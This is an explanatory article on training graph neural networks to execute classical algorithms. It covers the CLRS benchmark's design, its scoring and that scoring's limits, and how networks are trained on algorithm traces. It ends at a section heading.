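# Training neural networks to execute classical algorithms: the CLRS benchmark and neural algorithmic reasoning

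## What does it mean to train a neural network to execute an algorithm?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to carry out known algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two places. An algorithm is a fixed procedure made of simple operations that turns any valid input into the right output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets these parameters, rather than a person writing the network's rules by hand. It runs the network on examples, measures how far its predictions are from the right ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

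An algorithm comes with a guarantee, which *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes as a pair of conditions. If the input meets the precondition (a finite list of integers, say), the output will meet the postcondition (the same integers in ascending order). This holds for lists of every length. A network that has learned to sort from examples normally has no such guarantee, however many tests it has passed, but it can adapt to problems that nobody has specified exactly. Researchers want systems that learn from data but have some of an algorithm's reliability. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a limited guarantee for one type of network, showing that it can learn several classical algorithms exactly, up to an input size that depends on how many bits the network uses to store its variables.

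People use the term "neural algorithmic reasoning" loosely. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition in which a system counts if it learns to carry out an algorithmic procedure through its own internal computation, without calling an outside program. This excludes a network that only prepares the input for a conventional solver. It also excludes a general-purpose predictor trained on the answers to an algorithmic problem, if nothing in its design or training pushes it towards the procedure.

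### Answers and traces

A training example can contain only a problem and its answer, or also the intermediate steps. Breadth-first search illustrates the difference. It explores a graph, which is a set of points (nodes), some of them joined by links (edges), outward from a starting node. The search reaches a node as soon as it has reached one of the node's neighbours. Each newly reached node records as its parent the neighbour through which the search arrived. For example, a search might start at s in a graph of four nodes in a row, s–a–b–c.

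| Step | Nodes reached so far | Parent recorded at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | s points to itself, by convention |
| 1 | s, a | a points to s |
| 2 | s, a, b | b points to a |
| 3 | s, a, b, c | c points to b |

In the input-output pair, the input is the graph with its starting node s, and the output is the four final parent pointers. Following the pointers back from any node gives a shortest path to s. The trace is the ordered record of everything in the table. Researchers use the word "hint" for an intermediate value from the trace, such as the set of nodes reached so far, that a network has to predict during training. A trace can be split into small training examples. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) defines one element of a trace as the input to a single step together with that step's output, which here would be one row of the table and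 the row after it.

Different algorithms can produce the same answers. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up, but on the path s–a–b–c it ends with the same four pointers as breadth-first search. If an edge is added between s and c, breadth-first search reaches c directly from s, while a depth-first search that goes to a first reaches c through b and records b as its parent. Answers for simple paths are therefore not enough to determine which of the two algorithms a network should learn. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which supplies traces for thirty textbook algorithms, points out more generally that a small set of input-output pairs may not identify the underlying algorithm.

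With sorting, more input-output examples would not help identify the algorithm, because every correct sorting algorithm gives the same output for the same input and only the traces differ. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and inserts each into its place among those already sorted, so the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Bubble sort sweeps along the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. After one left-to-right sweep it has 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, a state that never occurs in the insertion sort.

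### Graph neural networks

Most work in the field uses graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. Many problems that do not look like graphs also fit this format. In the CLRS benchmark, for example, each item of a list to be sorted is a node. The network keeps a vector, a short list of numbers, for every node and updates all the vectors together in rounds. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) brought several existing models for predicting the properties of molecules into one framework of this kind, called message passing.

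1. For every edge, a small function M computes a message from the vectors of the two nodes and any data on the edge, such as its length.
2. Each node combines the messages arriving from its neighbours into one, by adding them up, averaging them, or taking the largest value in each position.
3. A second function U computes the node's new vector from its old vector and the combined message.

With the maximum as the way of combining, this is

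new hᵢ = U( hᵢ , max over neighbours j of M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) )

where hᵢ is the vector of node i and eᵢⱼ is the data on the edge between i and j.

Breadth-first search fits this form almost exactly if each vector is a single number, 1 for a reached node and 0 for any other. The message is the sender's number, the combination is the maximum, and the update takes the larger of the node's old number and the combined message. Three rounds on the path s–a–b–c reproduce the growing set of reached nodes in the table. In a real network, the vectors are longer, M and U start with random parameters, and training has to find a rule that behaves like this one.

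The choice between sum and maximum affects how well the network handles larger graphs. With a sum, a node with one reached neighbour receives 1 and a node with thirty receives 30, and U has to treat both alike even if the training graphs were too small to produce a total of 30. With the maximum, both nodes receive 1. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, reasoned that the maximum should suit most classical graph algorithms best because they choose one option among a node's neighbours, and in their experiments it performed best on larger graphs. The idea that a network learns more easily when its parts match the sub-steps of the algorithm is called algorithmic alignment, and there are theorems about it.

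The network uses the same M and U for every edge and every node, and in this field usually for every round as well. The number of parameters therefore does not depend on the size of the graph. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) points out that a single network can operate on graphs of different sizes and shapes. An ordinary network with one input slot per item cannot take a seventeenth item if it has sixteen slots. A graph network needs only more rounds to handle a longer row of nodes. A row of four takes three rounds, and a row of a thousand takes 999. The component applied in each round is called the processor. If training made it match the rule of breadth-first search exactly, it would give correct answers on a graph of any size.

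### Small inputs in training, larger ones in testing

Training rarely produces a network that matches the algorithm exactly. A network that accepts graphs of any size will also give wrong answers at any size, and it usually does well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on others. Test inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training inputs, with the same range of sizes and kinds of graph, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) observes that increasing the number of nodes in the test graphs is often enough to destroy most of a network's predictive power.

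Size generalisation means staying correct on inputs larger than any in training, and it has become the field's main test. This is partly because size is easy to vary, but the better reason is that a real algorithm works on lists of any length. A network that sorts sixteen items and fails on sixty-four has probably learned regularities of short lists along with, or instead of, the procedure. In their 2019 paper, Veličković and colleagues compared this to programming, where a programmer can check only fairly small graphs by hand but still expects the program to work on graphs of any size. They trained on graphs of 20 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,500. The CLRS benchmark trains on at most 16 items and tests on 64.

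### Why not just run the program?

A few lines of code can sort a list perfectly, faster than any network and with a proof of correctness. He and colleagues want every paper in the field to explain why a network is worth training despite this. They concede that a learned substitute is hard to defend when a classical method efficiently solves a well-specified problem, or when the user needs a certificate that the answer is optimal. There are still two reasons to train one.

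One reason to train networks to execute algorithms is to study how networks reason and extrapolate. Algorithms suit this purpose unusually well because researchers can generate as many correctly solved examples as they like, at any input size, and can control how far test inputs lie from the training inputs. They also know the intermediate steps and which subroutines two algorithms share. Almost none of this is true of photographs or ordinary prose, where it is hard even to define a problem four times larger.

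The other reason is practical, and Veličković and Blundell illustrate it with rail networks. In a 1955 report for the RAND Corporation, T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross studied rail bottlenecks by treating junctions as nodes and giving each stretch of track a single number for its capacity. This abstraction led to decades of work on efficient algorithms for flows in networks. But Harris and Ross warned that estimating the capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art". If the estimates are poor, the algorithm finds an optimal solution for a network that differs from the real one.

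If a neural network replaces the human estimator and predicts one number per track, everything known about a track must still pass through a single value, which the solver treats as free of error. Veličković and Blundell call this the algorithmic bottleneck. They propose replacing the solver too, with a processor that has learned to imitate the algorithm and works on vectors of many numbers. They would train the processor on artificial examples, freeze it, add new input and output layers suited to the raw data, and train those layers on the real task, so that an error in the final answer can correct the way the system reads the data. Whether frozen processors transfer this well needs to be tested, and Veličković and Blundell's early evidence came mainly from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

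### From reading programs to imitating them

Researchers were training networks to compute before the term "neural algorithmic reasoning" existed, and some of the first attempts trained them only on final answers. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. The network learned to read short Python programs character by character and output the number each would print. One program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and the correct output is 25011. The programs had to be simple enough to run in a single pass with constant memory, which ruled out nested loops. On the separate task of adding two nine-digit numbers, the network reached 99% accuracy. However, Zaremba and Sutskever gave it the correct earlier digits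 when scoring each digit, and they expected a lower score if it had to write the whole answer unaided.

A memory of fixed size is a handicap when the working space an algorithm needs grows with its input. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, therefore gave a network an external memory of 128 rows, which it could learn to read and write through ordinary training. From input-output pairs alone, the system learned to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, and one of 120 with a few local errors and one duplicated item that pushed the rest back a place. An LSTM without the external memory broke down soon after 20. Graves and colleagues inspected the memory and found that the network wrote each item to the next row, went back to the start and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would. The network was worse at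 counting. After training on up to ten repetitions of a sequence, it could not tell when to stop if the task required more. According to *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks*, such general-purpose neural computers were often hard to train, and simpler models almost always beat them in practice.

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, changed the training data. Their network learned from full execution traces, which for bubble sort include each comparison, swap and pointer move, and it chose at every step which small subprogram to call next. Trained on 1,216 example traces of arrays of 2 to 20 numbers, it learned to sort arrays of up to about 60. Beyond that, its sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. An LSTM trained on the same number of examples without the steps failed beyond length 25. On arrays of exactly 20 numbers, the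 trace-trained network needed 8 examples to sort almost perfectly, while the LSTM needed more than 250.

Some of the advantage came not from traces but from arranging the work so that each step needed only nearby information. In an addition test, Reed and de Freitas trained their network on sums of up to 20 digits, and it made no errors at any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. But a plain sequence model reached just over 2,000 digits once they lined up the two numbers so that the model received each pair of digits to be added at the same time.

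Another drawback of traces is that somebody must already have the algorithm and record its steps. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) treats this as the main limitation of Reed and de Freitas's method. It replaces the traces with tests of whether each program has finished correctly, and reports that this works as well as training on traces.

In the same year, Veličković and colleagues trained graph neural networks on traces, whereas earlier work on graph problems had almost always trained networks on final solutions. They trained a network to reproduce the individual steps of breadth-first search and the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm at the same time, with one processor shared between the two. In a separate experiment, they trained on the steps of Prim's algorithm, which links all the nodes of a graph with the lowest total edge weight.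 Their version of breadth-first search recorded only whether each node had been reached, and the parent pointers came from Bellman-Ford.

Veličković and Blundell named this field neural algorithmic reasoning in 2021 and defined it as "the art of building neural networks that are able to execute algorithmic computation". By then many groups were working on it, but they used different algorithms, data and tests, which made their results hard to compare directly. Veličković and colleagues published the CLRS benchmark in 2022 to give these groups a common standard.

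## What does the CLRS benchmark contain, and what does its score measure?

CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The benchmark's dataset, CLRS-30, contains inputs, answers and traces for thirty algorithms from the book. Veličković and colleagues followed the book's pseudocode as closely as they could. They also published the code that generates the data, so other researchers can produce new inputs, change their size or add an algorithm.

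### From 94 candidates to thirty algorithms

A survey of the textbook turned up 94 algorithms and data structures. Veličković and colleagues then made four cuts.

- They left out NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as inputs grow, because the benchmark needs reliable answers for large inputs.
- They left out problems whose answer is a number. Earlier papers had stored numbers in different ways and measured the errors differently, which made such results hard to compare. This cut removed most of number theory, linear programming and maximum flow. Shortest-path algorithms stayed, because their answer can be a set of pointers, with the path lengths as intermediate values only.
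- They left out data structures on their own, such as a heap, because updating one is not a task with an answer. Data structures can still appear inside an algorithm, as the heap does in heapsort.
- They left out algorithms that need memory beyond the items in the input, such as merge sort, because it is unclear how a trace should show memory that a program claims as it runs.

Thirty algorithms remained, in eight families of very unequal size.

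| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
| Searching (3) | Minimum, binary search, quickselect (finds the item of a given rank without sorting the whole list) |
| Divide and conquer (1) | Maximum subarray (finds the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum) |
| Greedy (2) | Activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming (3) | Matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
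| Graphs (12) | Breadth-first search, depth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal's and Prim's minimum spanning trees, and four shortest-path algorithms: Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, a version for graphs without cycles, and Floyd-Warshall |
| Strings (2) | Naïve string matching, Knuth-Morris-Pratt |
| Geometry (3) | Segment intersection, and two ways of finding a convex hull: Graham scan and Jarvis' march |

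### Every input becomes a graph

The benchmark represents an input of size n as a graph with n nodes. Each list item is a node, as in the earlier sorting example, and so is each character of both strings in string matching. Everything the algorithm reads, updates or returns is a feature of this graph, and each feature has three labels.

The stage is input, hint or output. Inputs and outputs occur once per example, while a hint has one value for every step of the trace. The location says whether the value sits on a node, on an edge (here meaning any pair of nodes) or on the graph as a whole. The type is one of five:

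- a scalar, which is a real number such as a path length;
- a category, which is one of a fixed set of classes;
- a mask, which is a yes-or-no mark;
- a "mask one", which marks exactly one node, such as the current value of a loop index;
- a pointer, with which a node names another node or itself.

The type also determines how training measures the error, for example by squared difference for scalars. Because the benchmark has no numerical answers, scalars never occur in the output stage. Breadth-first search, described earlier, has these main features:

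| Feature | Stage | Location | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the node | Input | Node | Scalar |
| Starting node | Input | Node | Mask one |
| Which nodes have an edge between them | Input | Edge | Mask |
| Reached so far | Hint | Node | Mask |
| Parent so far | Hint | Node | Pointer |
| Final parent | Output | Node | Pointer |

Every algorithm has the position feature. The positions run from 0 to 1 in equal steps along the list of nodes, which gives the network the order of the items where order matters. The benchmark also uses them to break ties. When an algorithm could go to either of two nodes next, it chooses the one with the smaller position, so each input has exactly one trace and one answer.

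The benchmark avoids adding extra nodes by storing some values on pairs of nodes. For example, the matrix chain order algorithm finds the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. With matrices of size 10×30, 30×5 and 5×60, starting with the first two takes 4,500 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 27,000. The algorithm fills a table with the minimum number for every stretch of the row. The benchmark stores each entry on the pair of nodes at the ends of that stretch, so the graph still has only n nodes.

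### Insertion sort on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1

Insertion sort uses an index j to pick the next item and an index i to find its place. The benchmark leaves every item in its node and records the order as predecessor pointers, because a network that moved the numbers, as an ordinary program would, would have to output numbers. Each node points to the item before it in the current list, and the head of the list points to itself.

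The trace therefore has three hints per step: the predecessor pointers, a mark on the node selected by j, and a mark on the node that the selected item goes in front of. The table labels each node with the number it holds.

| Step | Item picked (j) | Goes in front of (i) | List after the step | Pointers from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 5, 4, 3 |
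| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 3, 2, 1 |

Step 0 is the starting state, with both marks on the first node. At step 2, item 4 goes in front of 5, and three pointers change. Item 5 now points to 4, item 4 points to 2, and item 3 points to 5 instead of 4. No insertion changes more than three pointers. The pointers in the last row are the output, and following them back from 5 gives the sorted list in reverse.

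The textbook version has an inner loop that starts i at position j and shifts it back one place at a time until the item fits. On this list that takes 1, 1, 2 and 4 shifts, eight in all, but the trace has only four steps after the starting state. Veličković and colleagues dropped the inner loop because every node in a graph network can receive messages from all the others in one round. The network can therefore find the picked item's predecessor, the largest item in the sorted part that is smaller than it, by taking a single maximum.

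They treated the other algorithms the same way. Where a loop only scans the data for the best item, and the order of the scan does not matter, the trace usually skips the loop. They also tried to make each hint predictable from the previous one with a single round of message passing. The traces are parallel versions of the textbook procedures, with fewer steps than an ordinary processor would take. For 64 items, the textbook's insertion sort needs up to 2,016 shifts, while the trace has 63 insertions.

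### Training data, test data and the score

For each algorithm, the original protocol provides 1,000 training traces and 32 validation traces on inputs of 16 items, and 32 test traces on inputs of 64. Validation measures how well the network handles new inputs of the training size, and the test measures how well it generalises to larger ones. Veličković and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 traces, so it saw each training trace about 320 times. They kept the version with the best validation score and tested it.

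Some algorithms return one answer for the whole input, such as the smallest item or whether two segments cross. For these, 32 test inputs would give only 32 answers to score, while a sorting task would give 2,048 pointers. According to the software's documentation, Veličković and colleagues generated 64 times the usual number of validation and test traces for six such algorithms: minimum, binary search, quickselect, segment intersection and the two string matchers. Maximum subarray, whose answer is a start and an end, has 32 times the usual number.

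The inputs are random, with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Most graphs are Erdős–Rényi, meaning each pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, independently of the others. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) gives the original settings. The edge probability was 0.5 for most graph algorithms and 0.2 for articulation points, bridges and Kruskal's algorithm, whose traces would otherwise be very long. The string tasks used 20 characters in training, four of them the pattern to find, and 80 in testing.

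The score is the micro-F1 of the final answers. F1 combines precision P (the share of predicted marks that are right) and recall R (the share of true marks that the network found) into 2PR / (P + R). "Micro" means that the calculation pools all predictions for a task. With pointers, the network makes exactly one prediction per node, so the score is the share of pointers that are right. With yes-or-no marks, nodes that the network correctly leaves unmarked don't count toward F1, so a network that marks nothing scores zero.

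### The 2022 baselines

Veličković and colleagues tested five existing types of network as processors, training them on both the hints and the answers and averaging the results over three runs. The message-passing network let every node send messages to every other node, and each node combined incoming messages by taking their maximum. The Pointer Graph Network also took the maximum, but sent messages only along the edges and pointers in the inputs and hints. In the Deep Sets network, nodes exchanged no messages.

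| Network | Validation, 16 items (mean of 30 tasks) | Test, 64 items (mean of 30 tasks) | Test, 64 items (mean of 8 families) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 80.93% | 43.36% | 42.72% |
| Graph attention network | 95.66% | 44.69% | 43.17% |
| Memory network | 57.92% | 38.03% | 38.88% |
| Message-passing network | 96.63% | 51.02% | 44.99% |
| Pointer Graph Network | 89.47% | 52.31% | 50.84% |

The message-passing network was nearly perfect at the training size and lost almost half its score on inputs four times as large. The loss varied widely across algorithms. Its score fell from 100% to 99.89% on breadth-first search, from 100% to 6.54% on depth-first search, from 100% to 3.92% on naïve string matching, and from 96.74% to 19.81% on insertion sort. Segment intersection hardly changed, going from 93.84% to 93.44%, but two segments always have four endpoints, so the test inputs for this task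 are no larger than the training inputs. The memory network was the weakest model overall but by far the best at sorting, with 71.53%.

The 2022 paper's headline scores, 44.99% for the message-passing network and 50.84% for the Pointer Graph Network, are averages over the eight algorithm families. Maximum subarray is the only task in its family, so it counts as much as all twelve graph algorithms together. The Pointer Graph Network scored 65.23% on it and the message-passing network 20.30%, which accounts for about 5.6 of the 5.85 points between their headline scores. Averaged over the thirty tasks, the gap is only 1.3 points. Each network was the clear winner on eight algorithms. Later headline scores, such as the 97.04% in Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), are usually averages over the thirty tasks, so the comparable 2022 figure is 52.31%.

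An average also doesn't show how well each task separates stronger networks from weaker ones. On task scheduling, all five networks in the test, including the memory network, scored between 82.7% and 84.9%, so a score in the eighties on this task is weak evidence that a network can schedule tasks.

### Right items and right answers

The score measures how many individual items are correct, but a user usually needs the whole answer to be correct. Suppose a network sorting the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets four of the five pointers right but points item 3 to 1 instead of 2. It scores 80%, yet following the pointers back from 5 gives 5, 4, 3, 1, which leaves out 2. In early experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw that their network's pointers often did not form a valid ordering on larger inputs.

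If an answer consists of 64 pointers, each right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁶⁴. This is about 14% when p is 97% and about 53% when p is 99%. A network needs about 99.8% accuracy per pointer to get 90% of answers entirely right. Floyd-Warshall returns a pointer for each of 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of nodes, so even at 99.9% accuracy per pointer, fewer than 2% of its answers would be entirely right.

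Errors may not be independent. When 97% of pointers are correct, 97% of answers could also be correct if the errors all fell in a few test graphs, but no answer would be correct if every graph had one or two errors. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) found that, for a message-passing network on several graph problems, the measured share of fully correct graphs was within 3 percentage points of the estimate that assumes independent errors. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), which tests on much larger graphs, reports near-perfect node scores on breadth-first search, although almost every larger graph contained an error.

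The 14% applies to a single algorithm on which a network scores 97%, not to a benchmark average of 97%, which usually mixes many algorithms close to 100% with a few far below. The six algorithms that return a single choice have only one item to score, so their scores already measure whole answers.

### One accepted answer

The benchmark counts some correct answers as errors. In the four-node graph with edges s–a, a–b, b–c and s–c, node b is two steps from s through either a or c. Both are valid parents of b in a breadth-first search from s, but the benchmark's tie-breaking rule selects a, so a prediction of c is scored as wrong.

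Such ties are common in the test graphs. With an edge probability of 0.5 and 64 nodes, a node two steps from the start has on average about 15 valid parents, but only one matches the stored answer. The networks that score above 99% on breadth-first search have learned the tie-breaking rule as well as the search. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* points out that, because of ties, the share of graphs matching the stored answer is only a lower bound on the share solved correctly.

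The number of correct answers differs between algorithms. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, note that the benchmark's edge weights are real numbers, so two paths almost never have exactly the same length and Bellman-Ford has practically one correct answer. Depth-first search may explore neighbours in any order, so it usually has many correct answers.

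To study networks that return several solutions, Kujawa and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking, trained a network to predict how often each node was another's parent, and accepted any valid answer. For Bellman-Ford, they restricted the weights to 1, 2 and 3 to create ties. Taking the most probable parent for each node gave entirely correct shortest paths on 98% of 16-node graphs but only 50% of 64-node graphs, and the 64-node result varied greatly between training runs. On depth-first search, the same method got no 16-node graph right. Most of that failure comes from the method, because it also got none right when given the true frequencies. Averaging many valid trees loses the information about which parents belong to the same tree.

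### Few kinds of graph, and a known number of steps

Dense random graphs are a narrow test because their nodes lie very close together. In a 64-node graph with edge probability 0.5, a node without an edge to the start has 62 possible intermediate nodes, each of which connects the two with probability ¼. The chance that none does is 0.75⁶², about two in a hundred million. Breadth-first search therefore practically always finishes within two steps on the test graphs, and nearly always on the training graphs, so a near-perfect score does not show that a network can search along long paths. Weighted shortest paths are somewhat longer: Mohsenvand found that the longest one from the source in each official Bellman-Ford test graph has 4 to 7 edges, and that networks lost accuracy on graphs whose shortest paths had more edges. He and colleagues want future benchmarks to vary the kind of graph and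 the number of reasoning steps as well as the size. They also note that evaluations often leave out running time and robustness.

In the standard set-up, the test program applies the processor as many times as there are steps in the true trace, so the network does not decide when to stop. Knowing when to stop is part of executing an algorithm, and the Neural Turing Machine had trouble with it. The step count can also carry information about the answer. For example, naïve string matching ends at the first match, so the length of its trace depends on where the match is. Veličković and colleagues mention that a separate network can learn when to stop instead.

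The score covers only the final output, so a network can do well without reproducing the hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) examined the benchmark's insertion-sort baseline and found that it could produce a correct result without following the algorithm's steps.

### The same test after different training

Most papers since 2022 change how networks are trained but use the same test. Ibarz and colleagues found that networks easily overfit a fixed set of 1,000 traces, all of size 16, learning peculiarities of those examples along with the rule. They generated new traces throughout training, in sizes of 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16, and varied the density of the graphs and the length of the string pattern. They also replaced the evenly spaced positions with random ones in the same order, and made one hint an input for the eleven algorithms where that hint never changes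 during the trace. The largest training size was still 16, so the test problems were four times larger.

*FloydNet* (2026) compared training on the fixed dataset with training on an unlimited supply of new examples, and the extra data alone raised test scores on nearly all algorithms.

Mohsenvand divided the task-scheduling deadlines by the input size for one network, which the benchmark does not prescribe, and this raised the network's score on that task from 91.85% to 99.07%. In a separate comparison, Mohsenvand reports an average of 97.98% with standard inputs and training sizes for every task, and 98.35% with rescaled deadlines for task scheduling and eight extra training sizes for quickselect. A difference of a fraction of a point between two papers can therefore come from the training data or input format as easily as from the network.

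## How is a network trained on the steps of an algorithm?

A network trained on an algorithm's trace learns to predict one step at a time. Given the input and the state after one step, which the benchmark calls hints, it is trained to predict the state after the next step, and after the last step it predicts the answer. The networks that Veličković and colleagues tested on the benchmark all use an encode-process-decode design. Encoders turn the input and the current hints into vectors, a processor updates the vectors with one round of message passing, and decoders turn the updated vectors into predictions.

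### One step through the network

Ibarz and colleagues use this design with vectors of 128 numbers. Every input and every hint has its own encoder, a linear function that multiplies the value by learned weights to produce a vector. The network adds up the vectors of all the features that sit on the same node. For the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a source node, node i gets

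xᵢ = E₁(position of i) + E₂(is i the source?) + E₃(distance so far) + E₄(reached yet?)

In the same way, the encoders sum the features of each pair of nodes, such as edge weights and the parent pointers recorded so far, into a vector eᵢⱼ, and the features of the whole graph into a vector g. These vectors have the same size however many features an algorithm has, so one processor can work on any of the thirty algorithms. The encoders also read the input again at every step, so the network does not have to hold the edge weights in the state it carries between steps, which makes long runs more robust.

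The processor joins xᵢ to hᵢ, the carried state that node i kept from the previous step (all zeros at the start), and performs one round of message passing:

zᵢ = (xᵢ, hᵢ)

mᵢ = max over all nodes j of M(zᵢ, zⱼ, eᵢⱼ, g)

new hᵢ = U(zᵢ, mᵢ)

M is a small three-layer network and U has a single layer. Bellman-Ford fits this form well. If M output the negated sum of j's distance and the weight of the edge from j to i, the maximum would select the shortest route into i. Since messages also arrive from nodes that share no edge with i, M has to learn to give those messages values too low to be the maximum.

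The decoders are mostly linear functions too. One reads a distance from the new hᵢ, and another reads the probability that the search has reached node i. For a pointer, the decoder gives every pair of nodes a score sᵢⱼ and turns the scores of node i into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The node with the highest probability is the predicted target. A loss measures how far each prediction is from the trace, and its form depends on the feature's type.

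| Feature type | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | (predicted − true)² | Predicted 0.6, true 0.5: loss 0.01 |
| Mask | −ln of the probability given to the true value, yes or no | 0.9 for a true "yes": loss 0.11 |
| Category, mask one, pointer | −ln of the probability given to the right class or node | 0.8 for the right node: loss 0.22 |

Ibarz and colleagues combine these into

total loss = mean loss on the outputs + mean loss on the hints, over all hints and steps

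*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* writes the second term, the loss on the hints, as a sum over steps. A sum gives the hints more weight in a long trace than in a short one, while a mean keeps their weight constant. Without this term, the network would train only on input-output pairs. Training adjusts the encoders, the processor and the decoders together to reduce the total loss.

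### Bellman-Ford in three rounds

Bellman-Ford gives each node a tentative distance from the source. In every round, each node checks whether one of its neighbours offers a shorter route:

new dᵢ = min( dᵢ , smallest dⱼ + wⱼᵢ over neighbours j )

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight of the edge from j to i. The node records the neighbour on its best route as its parent. The rounds are synchronous, so all nodes use the distances from the end of the previous round. The example graph has edges s–a of weight 0.2, s–b of 0.9, a–b of 0.3 and b–c of 0.4, and the algorithm starts from s. Each cell shows a distance and a parent.

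| Round | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, s | unreached | unreached | unreached |
| 1 | 0, s | 0.2, s | 0.9, s | unreached |
| 2 | 0, s | 0.2, s | 0.5, a | 1.3, b |
| 3 | 0, s | 0.2, s | 0.5, a | 0.9, b |

In round 1, c still has no distance, because its only neighbour, b, had none at the end of round 0. In round 2, b's distance falls to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 through a, while c gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 from b's old distance. In round 3, c's distance falls to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A fourth round would change no distances.

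A network cannot work with an infinite distance for unreached nodes. In their 2019 paper, Veličković and colleagues replaced infinity with 1 plus the length of the longest shortest path in the graph, which would be 1.9 here. The benchmark uses a separate yes-or-no mark to record whether a node has a distance yet.

After every round, the hint losses compare the network's distances, marks and pointers with the corresponding row of the table. At round 1, the target for b is a distance of 0.9 with s as parent, although neither is part of the final answer. A network that already gave 99% probability to a, b's final parent, and 1% to s would have a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, on that pointer. The hints thus push the network towards the algorithm's order of work as well as its result.

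The benchmark leaves out numerical answers, so it scores only the final pointers. The distances can be recovered from them. Following the pointers from c gives b, a and s, and adding the input weights along the way gives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Scoring pointers also makes the result less sensitive to numerical error. In round 2, the network chooses b's parent by comparing distances of 0.9 and 0.5, so it could overestimate a's distance by nearly 0.4 and still choose correctly. But where two routes differ by only 0.01, a tiny error can change the pointer. The pointers in this example are already final after round 2, so getting the last round's distance wrong would not lower the network's score.

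### True hints or the network's own

At test time there is no trace, so the hints the network predicts at one step become its input at the next. This is called a rollout. During training the true hints are available, and feeding them to the network instead of its own predictions is called teacher forcing.

Suppose the network predicts 0.6 for b after round 2, when the true value is 0.5. With teacher forcing, round 3 starts from 0.5, and the network can still predict 0.9 for c. In a rollout, round 3 starts from 0.6, and correct addition gives 1.0. Teacher forcing keeps one mistake from spoiling later steps during training, but it gives the network no practice at continuing from incorrect hints. It replaces only the hints, so the carried state still comes from the network's own earlier steps.

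Small errors accumulate quickly. Sorting 16 items by insertion takes 15 steps, and sorting 64 takes 63. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the shorter run has an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) of containing no errors, and the longer run has a 53% chance (0.99⁶³). For 90% of the longer runs to contain no errors, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600 steps.

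Real errors are not independent. If the network follows the Bellman-Ford rule, which always keeps the minimum, it corrects a distance that is too large as soon as it finds a better one through a neighbour, but it never corrects a distance that is too small. Other errors put the network in states unlike any in its training data, which makes the next error more likely.

In 2022, Veličković and colleagues used a compromise called noisy teacher forcing. At each training step they fed back the true hint with probability 0.5 and the network's own prediction otherwise. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the original model needed this because, without true hints, losses tended to grow without limit along a trace whenever there were scalar hints such as distances. But a network trained this way rarely runs for many steps on its own predictions, as it must at test time, when it gets no true hints. If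 the draws are independent, the chance of fifteen steps in a row without a true hint is 1 in 32,768.

### The changes of Ibarz and colleagues

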